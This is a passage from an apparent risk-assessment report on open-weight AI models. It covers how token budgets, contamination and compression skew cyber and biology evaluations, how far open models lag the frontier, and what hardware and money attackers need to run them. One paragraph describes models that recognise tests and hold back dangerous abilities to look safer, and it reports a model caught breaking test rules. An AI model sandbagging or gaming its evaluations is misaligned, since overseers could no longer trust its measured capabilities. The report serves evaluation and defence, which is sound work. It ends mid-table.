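Outsiders can't fully check the step from "worse than o3" to "below High" either. METR (2025), which reviewed the method under a non-disclosure agreement, notes that o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, falling short only on ProtocolQA. Much of the reassurance therefore came from that one test. METR asked for clear criteria for "High" and learned that OpenAI decides through a holistic process. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had internal thresholds, set in advance, but did not share them.

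The review was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days, and it did not ask METR whether to release the weights. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI counts nine as adopted. METR judged that OpenAI carried out five of the six most urgent ones and part of the sixth, which concerned criteria. The review left out better-resourced actors, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own research and then publishes the result. Such a company could put a more dangerous model into circulation without intending any harm.

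Nobody outside OpenAI repeated the experiment, the most thorough published test of its kind. In a later account of its external testing, OpenAI explains that it asked outsiders to review its methods and results instead because the fine-tuning was so resource-intensive, which is understandable.

The result can also go out of date. In October 2025 OpenAI applied it to gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models fine-tuned from gpt-oss to classify text, because the fine-tuning had added no biological or cyber data. After two months, that was a reasonable shortcut. By late 2026 an assessor should also check whether anyone has found better ways to use the same weights. Many of the cyber failures came from poor time management and lack of persistence, which better software around a model can partly correct.

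### How the token budget changes a score

Wallace and colleagues checked whether more inference compute would improve the biology version. They had several copies of the model answer each multiple-choice question on tacit knowledge and took the most common answer. More copies did not raise the score. Voting helps only where the right answer is already the model's most common one, so adding copies can't supply facts the model lacks.

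Extra computation is much more useful when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. In March 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security firm Irregular published results from much longer cyber tests than usual. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt, with software that condensed their earlier work so they could keep track of it. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the larger budgets than older ones did.

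Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the hypothetical case of a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, and each doubling adds about 5.4 points, so testers who stopped at 10 million tokens would have measured about 18%. If the developer's threshold were 25%, the model would have passed as safe even though it exceeds the threshold with 50 million tokens.

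A long attempt is cheap for an attacker. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average at the 50-million-token limit, and all cost less than $60. At that average, 367 attempts at one challenge would cost about $3,700, which is trivial for an adversary with a seven-figure budget. This estimate is rough because AISI tested other models on other tasks. The assessor pays much more in total, because a reliable estimate requires many tasks and several attempts at each.

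Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. With a tiny budget almost nothing succeeds, so each success is very expensive. This cost falls as the budget grows, then eventually rises again when the extra tokens mostly go to attempts that will fail anyway. The lowest point is a good estimate of what an economical attacker would spend. An assessor of the worst case should also test budgets beyond that point, because a state or a determined gang may pay for inefficient attempts.

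Token limits also distort estimates of how long a task a model can complete. AISI's later post *More compute, more capability* compares the tokens that models needed with the time that skilled people needed on AISI's own cyber tasks and METR's software tasks. Token use grew roughly as human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person eight times as long needs about four to eight times as many tokens. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. One of AISI's cyber ranges would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

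Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased AISI's estimate of frontier models' 80% time horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14 hours. It also made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper. That change would shorten a doubling time of four months to two and a half, so assessors who schedule tests by doubling times need to know which token limit was used to estimate them.

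More tokens do not always help. AISI found that every model levelled off within its usual budget on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares an offensive test, Cybench, with a defensive one, BOTS v1, in which agents investigate security logs. More spending raised success on Cybench, but the agents that spent the most on BOTS v1 did not necessarily do best, because they often kept searching the logs after missing the important clue. Two benchmarks are too few to conclude that cheap computation favours attackers, but they are enough to show that no single correction factor fits every kind of task.

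*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a curve may also appear to flatten because of a limit on turns or time. Evaluators can usually tell from the logs whether this happened. If many failed attempts ended at a limit, the score is a lower bound. If the model submitted wrong answers with most of its budget unspent, a larger budget alone is unlikely to help.

Assessors should also report how they counted tokens. CAISI allowed GLM-5.2 one million "weighted" tokens on its CTF benchmark, nominally a fiftieth of AISI's limit. But CAISI counts a token the model rereads as 2% of a token it writes, and agents constantly reread their earlier work, so the real difference between the two budgets may be much smaller.

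### Other ways a test can mislead

A model that has memorised benchmark questions, a problem known as contamination, looks better than it is. Usually, such a model does well on a public benchmark but poorly on fresh problems. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. CAISI found it only 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified, which is public. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 was 36 points behind GPT-5.5, and CAISI also rated it significantly below the older Opus 4.6.

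Contamination would produce this pattern, but other causes are possible. Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by 6 points on the public test and lost to it by 17 on the private one, so the two tests probably measure somewhat different skills. The private result is still the safer guide for a risk assessment, because real targets do not come with published solutions.

Cheating also inflates scores. A model with a browser can look up the solution to a public puzzle instead of working it out. In the gpt-oss cyber tests, Wallace and colleagues used o3 to list websites with solutions and blocked them all, along with nearly every page that contained a challenge's name or its hidden text. They saw no cheating afterwards. In some of the biology tests with browsing, a classifier flagged suspicious searches and people reviewed them. Testers still need to read what a model did as well as its score, because GLM-5.3,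 the successor to GLM-5.2, was later caught breaking the rules of its tests.

Storing each weight with fewer bits makes a model cheaper to run but can make it less accurate, so a test of a compressed copy may understate what the original can do. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, as Z.ai apparently does in its own service. To check whether this made the model less accurate, CAISI repeated two of Z.ai's published tests, in science and mathematics, and got the same results. That is good evidence for short questions but weaker evidence for a hacking task with hundreds of steps, where small errors have more chances to accumulate. This is hardly a problem for gpt-oss, because OpenAI compressed most of the weights to about 4 bits during training and published them in that form.

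Bengio and colleagues describe models' growing ability to recognise tests. A model that recognises a test may hold back a dangerous ability or refuse more carefully than it would for a real user, which makes it look safer than it is. An assessor can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, and can compare its behaviour on artificial and more realistic tasks. Neither check is conclusive, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Malicious fine-tuning should help against deliberate underperformance, because it rewards the model for succeeding, but only in the skills that the testers train.

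The strongest models have reached the limit of what AISI's narrow cyber suite can measure, as they have with METR's tasks. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the suite's longest tasks, which take a person up to 12 hours, even with only 2.5 million tokens. A larger token budget can't reveal much more because the models have few tasks left to solve.

For open-weight models, under-elicitation is probably the most common error, because outside testers often know less than the developer about how to run them. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on CAISI's mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai recommends, which does little more than prescribe the format of the answer. CAISI also notes that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, software and token budgets. If testers get the most out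 of closed models and less out of open ones, the open models will look further behind than they are.

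## Measuring how far open-weight models trail the frontier

DeepSeek published V4 Pro, an open-weight model, in April 2026. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about two months behind the best American models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found it five months behind on short hacking tasks. CAISI tested it in five subjects and found it eight months behind.

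The lag is the time between a closed-weight model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. Assessors use it to judge how long a dangerous capability will stay behind a provider's safeguards. The measured lag depends on the tasks, how close a match has to be, and the day from which the count starts.

### Matching an open model to an earlier closed one

AISI measures the lag most directly. Its testers give open and closed models the same tasks under the same limits, find the closed model whose score is closest to the open model's, and take the time between the two release dates as the lag.

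For short tasks, AISI used 70 problems from its suite of 96 so it could compare new models with ones it had tested years earlier. Of these, 18 suit a technical person with little security experience, 25 suit someone with one to three years of it, 19 suit someone with three to ten years, and 8 need more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released 4.3 months earlier, on 5 February. The match held at all four levels of difficulty, though the top level has only eight tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI got the same matches when it ran all 96 tasks with a budget of 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million, even though a larger budget could have favoured the closed models.

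AISI also ran the models on The Last Ones, its simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. Each model got ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even when it was new. AISI summarizes its results as a lag of 4 to 7 months, but V4 Pro's lag on this simulation must be longer than 7 months.

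AISI gives the ranges less weight than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. It is also hard to tell why a model stops. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, either because it could not do the next piece of hacking or because it lost track of a long plan. The cause matters to an assessor because better software around the model might fix the second problem within weeks.

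Matching scores needs no statistical model, and anyone can follow it. But it only works on tasks that all the models have attempted, and it gives a rough answer when no closed model has a similar score.

### CAISI's common scale

CAISI combines many benchmarks into one number by using item response theory, a method from educational testing. When students answer exam questions, the method estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. CAISI treats the models as students and the benchmark tasks as questions. In its version, the chance that a model solves a task depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty:

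**Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) ÷ 400))**

The 400 sets the size of a point, so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten. A 200-point lead multiplies them by the square root of ten, or about 3.2. If the weaker model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so a model 200 points stronger has odds of 3.2 to 1 and solves it 76% of the time.

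The same lead has a different effect on easy and hard tasks:

| Weaker model's chance | Chance with a 200-point lead | Chance with a 400-point lead |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 34% |
| 50% | 76% | 91% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% |

CAISI put V4 Pro at 800 points, Opus 4.6 at 999 and GPT-5.5 at 1260. Opus 4.6 leads V4 Pro by 199 points, so it should solve about 76% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 460 points and should solve about 93% of them.

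To turn points into months, an assessor needs to know how fast the frontier is rising:

**Lag in months = gap in points ÷ points the frontier gains per month**

Suppose, as an invented example, that the frontier gains 50 points a month. V4 Pro's gap of 460 points is then a lag of 9.2 months. If the frontier gains 60 points a month, the lag is 7.7 months, and at 40 points it is 11.5. Uncertainty in the scores matters less than uncertainty in this rate. CAISI gives a margin of 28 points either way for both models, and even if both scores were off by the full margin in opposite directions, the lag would change by only about a month at the 50-point rate.

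CAISI fits straight trend lines to the frontier models released since OpenAI's o1, the first frontier reasoning model. It compares American with Chinese models, which is nearly the same as comparing closed with open ones, because the strongest open models in these tests came from China. It found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was released eight months earlier.

A single ability score doesn't show how a model's results vary by subject. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of CAISI's nine benchmarks, one in science and all three in mathematics, but its overall score was 199 points lower. It led on those four by between one and five percentage points, and trailed by 14 on hacking puzzles, 16 on rewriting programs in another language and 17 on abstract reasoning. With this kind of scoring, a good result in one subject can make up for a bad one in another, so an assessor of cyber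 risk should not rely on the overall score. CAISI fitted a separate cyber scale when it assessed GLM-5.2.

### Epoch's composite index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also combines many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *How far do open weights trail the frontier* notes that the index is itself built on item response theory. Epoch differs from CAISI mainly in how it converts scores into a lag in months.

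For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The time since that date is the lag for that day, and Epoch averaged the lags over the period. To test for significance, it resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. An open model counted as having caught up with an earlier leader if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations.

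The average lag was four months. The 5% rule favors open models, because a model that is very probably weaker than the old leader can still count as matching it. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months.

Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K2.6 shows how the daily count works. It scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had taken the frontier past that level on 18 November 2025, with a score of 153.5. Under the strict rule, the lag was five months on the day Kimi K2.6 was released, and it grew to more than six by 28 May because no better open model had appeared in Epoch's data. AISI and CAISI measure a model's lag on its release date, when the lag is shortest.

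The starting date can matter even more. When an open model matches a former leader's score, AISI and CAISI count the lag from the day that leader came out, while Epoch counts from the day a better model replaced it. CAISI matched V4 Pro with GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, and reported a lag of eight months. GPT-5 stayed at or near the top of Epoch's index until Gemini 3 Pro appeared in November, so Epoch's rule could give a lag of about five months for the same match. Much of the apparent disagreement between CAISI and Epoch may come from this choice.

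Epoch also reports an average gap of 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. It compares this gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The same data therefore support a lag of four, six or about eight months, depending on the rule for converting scores into time.

### Why one model has several lags

Five measurements of GLM-5.2 are available. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) provides the one on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of public benchmarks. Each lag below is the time from a closed model's release to GLM-5.2's release.

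| What the test measured | Matching closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4.3 months |
| CAISI's cyber scale | Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months |
| CAISI's overall scale | GPT-5.2 | 6.1 months |
| AISI's 32-step range | Opus 4.5 | 6.7 months |

The two institutes used different cyber tests and arrived at the same closed model, which is the best reason to trust the estimated lag of about four months on short cyber tasks. Elsewhere the estimates differ, with the shortest lags on well-known public benchmarks and the longest on long tasks.

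CAISI found much the same in Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025. It scored 93% on a set of competition mathematics problems, slightly above GPT-5, which was three months older. On the hacking test Cybench, it scored 40% against GPT-5's 74%. It also scored below Claude Opus 4, which was five and a half months older, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, which was three months older. Its lag was therefore less than three months in mathematics and more than five and a half months in hacking.

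AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, reached a similar result using third-party data. Open models were four months behind the frontier on the Artificial Analysis index and up to eight months behind on METR's time horizons. AISI suggested two possible reasons for the difference. Developers who are behind may tune their models more heavily to popular benchmarks, or open models may have more trouble with tasks that require many steps in a row.

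Good evidence supports the tuning explanation. DeepSeek's reported benchmarks put V4 Pro level with models two months older. CAISI, which had committed to its set of tests in advance, found the weakest results on tests missing from DeepSeek's report, and two of those tests were not public. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared trends on separate sets of public and private benchmarks and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It cautions that testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep test questions private, and that poor hosting can lower the scores. CAISI avoided that problem by running V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on its own servers.

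It is harder to say how much long tasks matter in themselves. Jack Clark, in *Import AI 465*, thinks that open models can look strong but still generalise less well than proprietary ones. He co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, so he is not a neutral judge. AISI's results fit his view, but they also fit a simpler explanation. The chances of success at each step multiply, so two models that look almost equal on short tasks can have very different success rates on a long one.

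An assessor should use the lag measured on tasks like those in the threat scenario. For a complete attack on a company network, that means starting from the 6.7 months in the table rather than the 3.4. AISI notes that it made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so its figures may slightly overstate the lag.

### Kimi K3 and the jump of April 2026

In April 2026, AISI recorded some of the largest gains in cyber capability since it began testing in 2023, from two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released two months later, reached the frontier level of February, a lag of four months. That lag does not indicate how long open models would take to reach the April level.

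Moonshot's Kimi K3 provided an early indication of how far open-weight models trail the frontier. Moonshot made the model available on 16 July and said it would publish the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared between those dates.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, average step reached (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
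| ExploitBench, score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench, tasks with a full exploit (of 41) | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |

ExploitBench is based on 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model receives the flawed version and the fix, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It gets partial credit for intermediate achievements, such as crashing the program. A full exploit lets the attacker run any code on the target. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that GLM-5.2 did not produce a full exploit.

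Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2, which had come out only a month earlier, and clearly worse than the leaders. The size of its gap to the leaders depends on the measure. Its partial-credit score was more than two-fifths of theirs, but it scored zero out of 41 on full exploits. This does not prove that it can't build one, since a model that succeeded 7% of the time would have about a 5% chance of failing on all 41.

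Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on the range, but it completed the entire attack in one of its ten runs, so the other nine must have averaged about 15 steps. The best closed models were far more reliable, finishing in six or seven runs out of ten. But an attacker who can repeat an attempt needs only one success, and the institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once somebody had given it a way in. The simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so these results are weak evidence of how the model would perform against well-protected targets.

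The institutes did not express Kimi K3's lag in months. On CAISI's scale, its cyber ability has a wider margin of error than other models' because the estimate rests on ExploitBench alone. Kimi K3 scored 32% on that benchmark, below the 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview that CAISI had measured two weeks earlier. Open models had therefore not caught up with GPT-5.5 on this benchmark twelve weeks after its release, so the lag was at least twelve weeks and still growing. The comparison is a little rough because GLM-5.2 scored 21% in the earlier tests and 24% in the later ones.

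The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 does well on general benchmarks and poorly on exploits. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Claude Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for offensive hacking, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see few good examples of it. The institutes switched such filters off when they tested the American models, so they measured abilities that could hardly have been copied through distillation.

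The mechanism is plausible, and if it is right, filters on closed models also slow the spread of dangerous skills to open ones. But the accusation is unproven, and one model's results are not enough to distinguish distillation from other causes, such as a lack of training on exploits. GLM-5.2 also doesn't fit the explanation well, because CAISI found it closer to the frontier in cyber than overall. That comparison predates much of the evidence on how far the April models had moved ahead, so tests of later open models in several subjects would be more informative.

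### Is the gap closing?

The best evidence that the lag is shrinking comes from AISI, which measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025 and 4 to 7 months for the two it tested in 2026. AISI's earlier tests were internal, so outsiders cannot check how it matched open models with frontier ones. The newer estimate also rests on only two models, and V4 Pro's result on the test range shows that its upper bound is slightly too low.

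Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag instead rose from three months and about 7 index points in October 2025 to four months and 8 points in May 2026. The earlier average covers almost three years and the later one only five months, so the increase may just reflect a bad stretch for open models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, reports a lag of about seven months in September 2026 on a test of understanding photographs of furniture assembly. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's cyber index in October, trailed the frontier by six to seven months.

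the-geek.ru's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, a second-hand account of tests by the evaluation company Vals, reports an even smaller gap, with a DeepSeek model completing 73% of the tasks on two simulated networks and OpenAI's restricted cyber model completing 81%. The models followed multi-step instructions, which may have removed much of the planning that open models find hard. Without details of the tests, this result justifies further measurement but not revising the other estimates.

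Long-run charts of the lag also depend on the choice of benchmarks. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against using a single set of benchmarks for all past models, because "every benchmark is a product of a particular era". Nearly all models from 2023 fail today's hard questions, so those questions barely distinguish them. Questions from 2023 are also little help in distinguishing today's models. The choice of index can even change the direction of the trend. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* redrew a popular chart with ECI in place of the Artificial Analysis index, and the lag no longer collapsed suddenly at the end.

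The *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the gap between open-weight and frontier models narrowed for a year and a half until January 2025, after which the trend varied by test. The lag in cyber capabilities was probably shorter in mid-2026 than in early 2025, but there is no good evidence of a steady decline, either in cyber or in general.

### Why a past lag does not forecast the next one

The lag at a given capability level can only be measured once an open model reaches that level. An average of measured lags therefore omits the levels open models have not yet reached, which matter most to an assessor, and this makes open models look quicker to catch up than they are. Medical researchers have the same problem when patients are still alive at the end of a study, because leaving those patients out makes survival look shorter than it is.

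A jump at the frontier can lengthen the lag even when open models improve at a steady pace. Suppose the best closed model scores 52 in February and 70 in April, and the best open model reaches 52 in June, four months behind. If open models keep improving by 3 points a month, they reach 70 in December, eight months after the closed model did. For this reason, AISI warns that its four-month result can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat the gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

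Epoch also cannot score every closed model. It needs enough public benchmark results, and leading companies sometimes hold back their strongest models for safety or commercial reasons. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, a lag counted from the release date is three months shorter than one counted from when the capability first existed.

Decisions by governments and companies can also change the lag. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes tighter American controls on renting advanced chips in Asia and stronger defences against distillation. It estimates that Chinese models could fall nine months behind, compared with Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months for open-weight models. This forecast is contestable. A few weeks after it appeared, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka,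 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's open model Ergo 177 days behind. If a leading American company published its best weights, the lag would fall to zero.

A short lag can also coincide with a large gap in ability. If the frontier has just advanced sharply, an open model can match the best system of three months ago and still be far behind today's best. Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 65.

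An assessor who has to plan ahead should use past lags to choose a range of dates, then test each important open release directly. If no open model has matched a capability, the lag is at least the time since a closed model first showed it. In July 2026, the lag for GPT-5.5's exploit-building was at least twelve weeks. A plan that assumed open models would match it after exactly four months would have relied on the lag for a different, smaller advance.

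## Estimating who can run and adapt the model

Anyone may download Kimi K3, but the file is 1.56 terabytes and no ordinary computer can run it. Whether a model is available to an attacker depends on the price of each attempt, the hardware, and the skill to use or change the model. Hosting companies can run the model for users who lack the hardware, although a licence may limit who can legally offer it.

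Efficient open models have made attempts to run or adapt a model much cheaper, and hosting and compression have made hardware less of an obstacle. These advances do much less to reduce the need for skill, and licences do little to stop criminals. An assessor who treats availability as a yes-or-no question is likely to overestimate how many people can alter a large model and underestimate how many can use a copy that someone else has altered.

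### What one attempt costs

AISI calculated the cost of its cyber tests using the developers' advertised prices. The costs per task cover only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| What the money buys | Closed model | Open model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 100-million-token range run | Opus 4.6: $85 | GLM-5.2: $46 | 1.8 |
| A reliably solved task | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 | 2.5 |
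| A 100-million-token range run | Opus 4.5: $85 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $1.19 | 71 |
| A reliably solved task | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $0.28 | 45 |

AISI ran the open models through other hosting companies, so its real costs may have differed.

On harder tasks, a cheap model can cost more per success than an expensive one because it fails more often. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones and Opus 4.6 always solves the task, GLM-5.2 must succeed in more than about 40% of its attempts to be cheaper per success (6.12 ÷ 15.17). Under the same assumptions, V4 Pro is cheaper than Opus 4.5 if it succeeds in more than about 2% of its attempts.

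Prices per token can exaggerate how much cheaper open models are to run. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's autumn survey, reports that open models cost about a tenth as much as closed ones in some uses. It compares GLM-5.2, at $4.40 per million output tokens, with Claude Fable 5, at $50. Opus 4.6 charges $25, nearly six times GLM-5.2's price, yet AISI's run on Opus 4.6 cost less than twice as much as its run on GLM-5.2. AISI paid $85 for 100 million tokens on Opus 4.6, or 85 cents per million, while the model's list price for input is $5 per million. Output is therefore probably a small part of such a run, and most of the tokens were probably earlier text that the model reread at a discount. An assessor should estimate the price of a whole attempt.

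Some closed models have also become cheap. Google's closed Gemini 4 Carbon costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to the November price list in IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking of models by users' votes. On the same list, GLM-5.3 costs $1.40 and $4.40, while Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40.

The price of using AI models is falling steeply. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the price of a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup* (2026) reports figures from OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models. Between January and November 2026, its customers' use of paid tokens grew 44-fold while their spending grew 7.6-fold, so the average price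 per token fell by 83%. Some of that drop may come from customers switching to cheaper models, and the figures do not separate open models from closed ones.

The difference between $85 and $46 is irrelevant to a gang that expects a million dollars from a successful attack. Low prices matter more to novices with little to spend and to people who need thousands of attempts, for example to search a large body of software for flaws. In the expected-harm sum, cheaper runs mostly raise the number of attempts.

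### How much memory a large model needs

Somebody who wants to run a model privately has to fit its weights into memory:

**Gigabytes of memory = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8**

GLM-5.3 has about 753 billion parameters, which need about 1,506 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would need 1,400 gigabytes at 4 bits each. The published Kimi K3 file is somewhat larger because Moonshot stored parts of the model at higher precision.

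Many large models are cheap to use because they are "mixtures of experts", in which only a small part of the network works on each token. Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion of its parameters for each token. This lowers the price by saving computation, but it saves little memory because the next token may use a different part of the network.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's information page, lists a Dell server with Nvidia B300 chips as compatible hardware. A user posting on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page estimated that the model needs at least eight B300s, with about 2.3 terabytes of memory in total, or sixteen of the smaller B200s. Yotta Labs (2026), a computing vendor, thinks a single eight-chip server is unrealistic, but its calculation assumes 192 gigabytes per chip, and a B300 has 288. It also reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for production use. That figure is for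 a business serving many customers, so an attacker running the model only for himself could use fewer chips.

An organised group can afford to rent the chips it needs. At an assumed $5 per chip-hour, eight B300s cost $40 an hour, or about $29,000 for a month of continuous use. That price would probably deter a hobbyist but not a ransomware gang. The group also needs someone who can set up the software and keep it running.

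### Compression and consumer hardware

Compression reduces the number of bits per parameter. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the compressed versions that Unsloth, an organisation that repackages open models, offered from 28 August 2026, the day Z.ai's weights appeared on Hugging Face. The averages in the last column are each file size divided by the number of parameters.

| Version of GLM-5.3 | Size | Average bits per parameter |
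|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 1,508 GB | 16 |
| 8-bit | 801 GB | 8.5 |
| 4-bit | 467 GB | 5.0 |
| 2-bit | 254 GB | 2.7 |
| "1-bit" | 217 GB | 2.3 |

The 4-bit version needs less than a third of the original's memory. Cornelißen says it would barely fit on an Apple Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes, which costs a little over €10,000. Little memory would remain for the model's working text, which takes up more space as a task gets longer, and the machine would be much slower than a rented server. The smallest version fits more easily but is noticeably lower in quality. No attacker gets both the full model's test score and the compressed model's hardware requirement, so an assessor should not combine them.

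Even 217 gigabytes is far too much for a gaming computer. An Nvidia RTX 5090, one of the best consumer graphics cards, has 32 gigabytes, so its users have to choose a much smaller model. Epoch AI estimates that the best models that fit on one such card, which it prices at under $2,500, match the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a Qwen model with about 30 billion parameters scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2025, slightly above the 52 of OpenAI's o1, released almost eight months before. The Qwen model has to be compressed to fit on the card, since it would need about 60 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter but needs about 15 at 4 bits.

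Epoch's data end in August 2025. Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. Its four measures are all general, such as science questions and users' preferences. Open models lag further behind on long hacking tasks than on such tests, and small models probably do too.

If the same lag held for cyber capabilities, a gaming card could run a model equal to the closed models of April 2026 sometime between October 2026 and April 2027. It would be risky to plan on the early date, and reckless to assume that home users will never run such a model. The four-month lag that Epoch AI measured in 2026 does not narrow the range, because it covers open models of any size, and the largest have grown even further beyond what home computers can run. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), an account of Hugging Face's summer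 survey, reports that the largest new Chinese open model in each of the first seven months of 2026 had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters.

### Hosting companies and licences

Most people who want to use a large open model do not need any of this hardware, because they can pay a provider to run the model for them. Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that when Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, OpenRouter already offered the model from seven providers. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

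Cornelißen considers hardware the main limit on who can run GLM-5.3. He argues that anyone who could assemble enough hardware could also have paid $20 for access to a commercial model, so the release lowers the barrier for attackers less than the headlines suggest. He is right that few people will run the model at home. But he also points out that a self-hosted model has no provider to block requests, and an attacker would pay extra for that.

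An attacker who wants to run an open-weight model has to choose between convenience and privacy. A hosting company can monitor its customers and close their accounts, and customers usually cannot alter the weights. Somebody who rents bare servers and installs a copy avoids most of that oversight but needs more money and skill. The copy does not include the developer's own filters. *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026) reports that Mistral warned of this when it published its trillion-parameter Mistral Large 4.

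Licences mainly affect companies. Under Kimi K3's licence, a business that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if its group's revenue has exceeded $20 million in twelve months. GLM-5.3's licence has a similar clause with a $10 billion threshold, and the companies it covers must pass a security review by Z.ai. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has the permissive MIT licence. 钛媒体's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026) reports that more than 80% of Chinese models above 20 billion parameters on Hugging Face have fairly permissive licences.

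A criminal can ignore all of these licence terms. The terms could still have an indirect effect, because a licence can give a developer some influence over the large hosting companies, which offer the easiest access to a big model. Z.ai could in principle use its review to require monitoring, although the review's high threshold means it covers only the largest firms. Until there is evidence of such an effect, an assessor should not count a licence as a barrier to deliberate misuse.

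### Four kinds of actor and one republished copy

Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of actor by what each can do with published weights. The last column of the table shows how their point about republished models applies to each kind.

| Kind of actor | What they can do alone | What they gain from someone else's altered copy |
|---|---|---|
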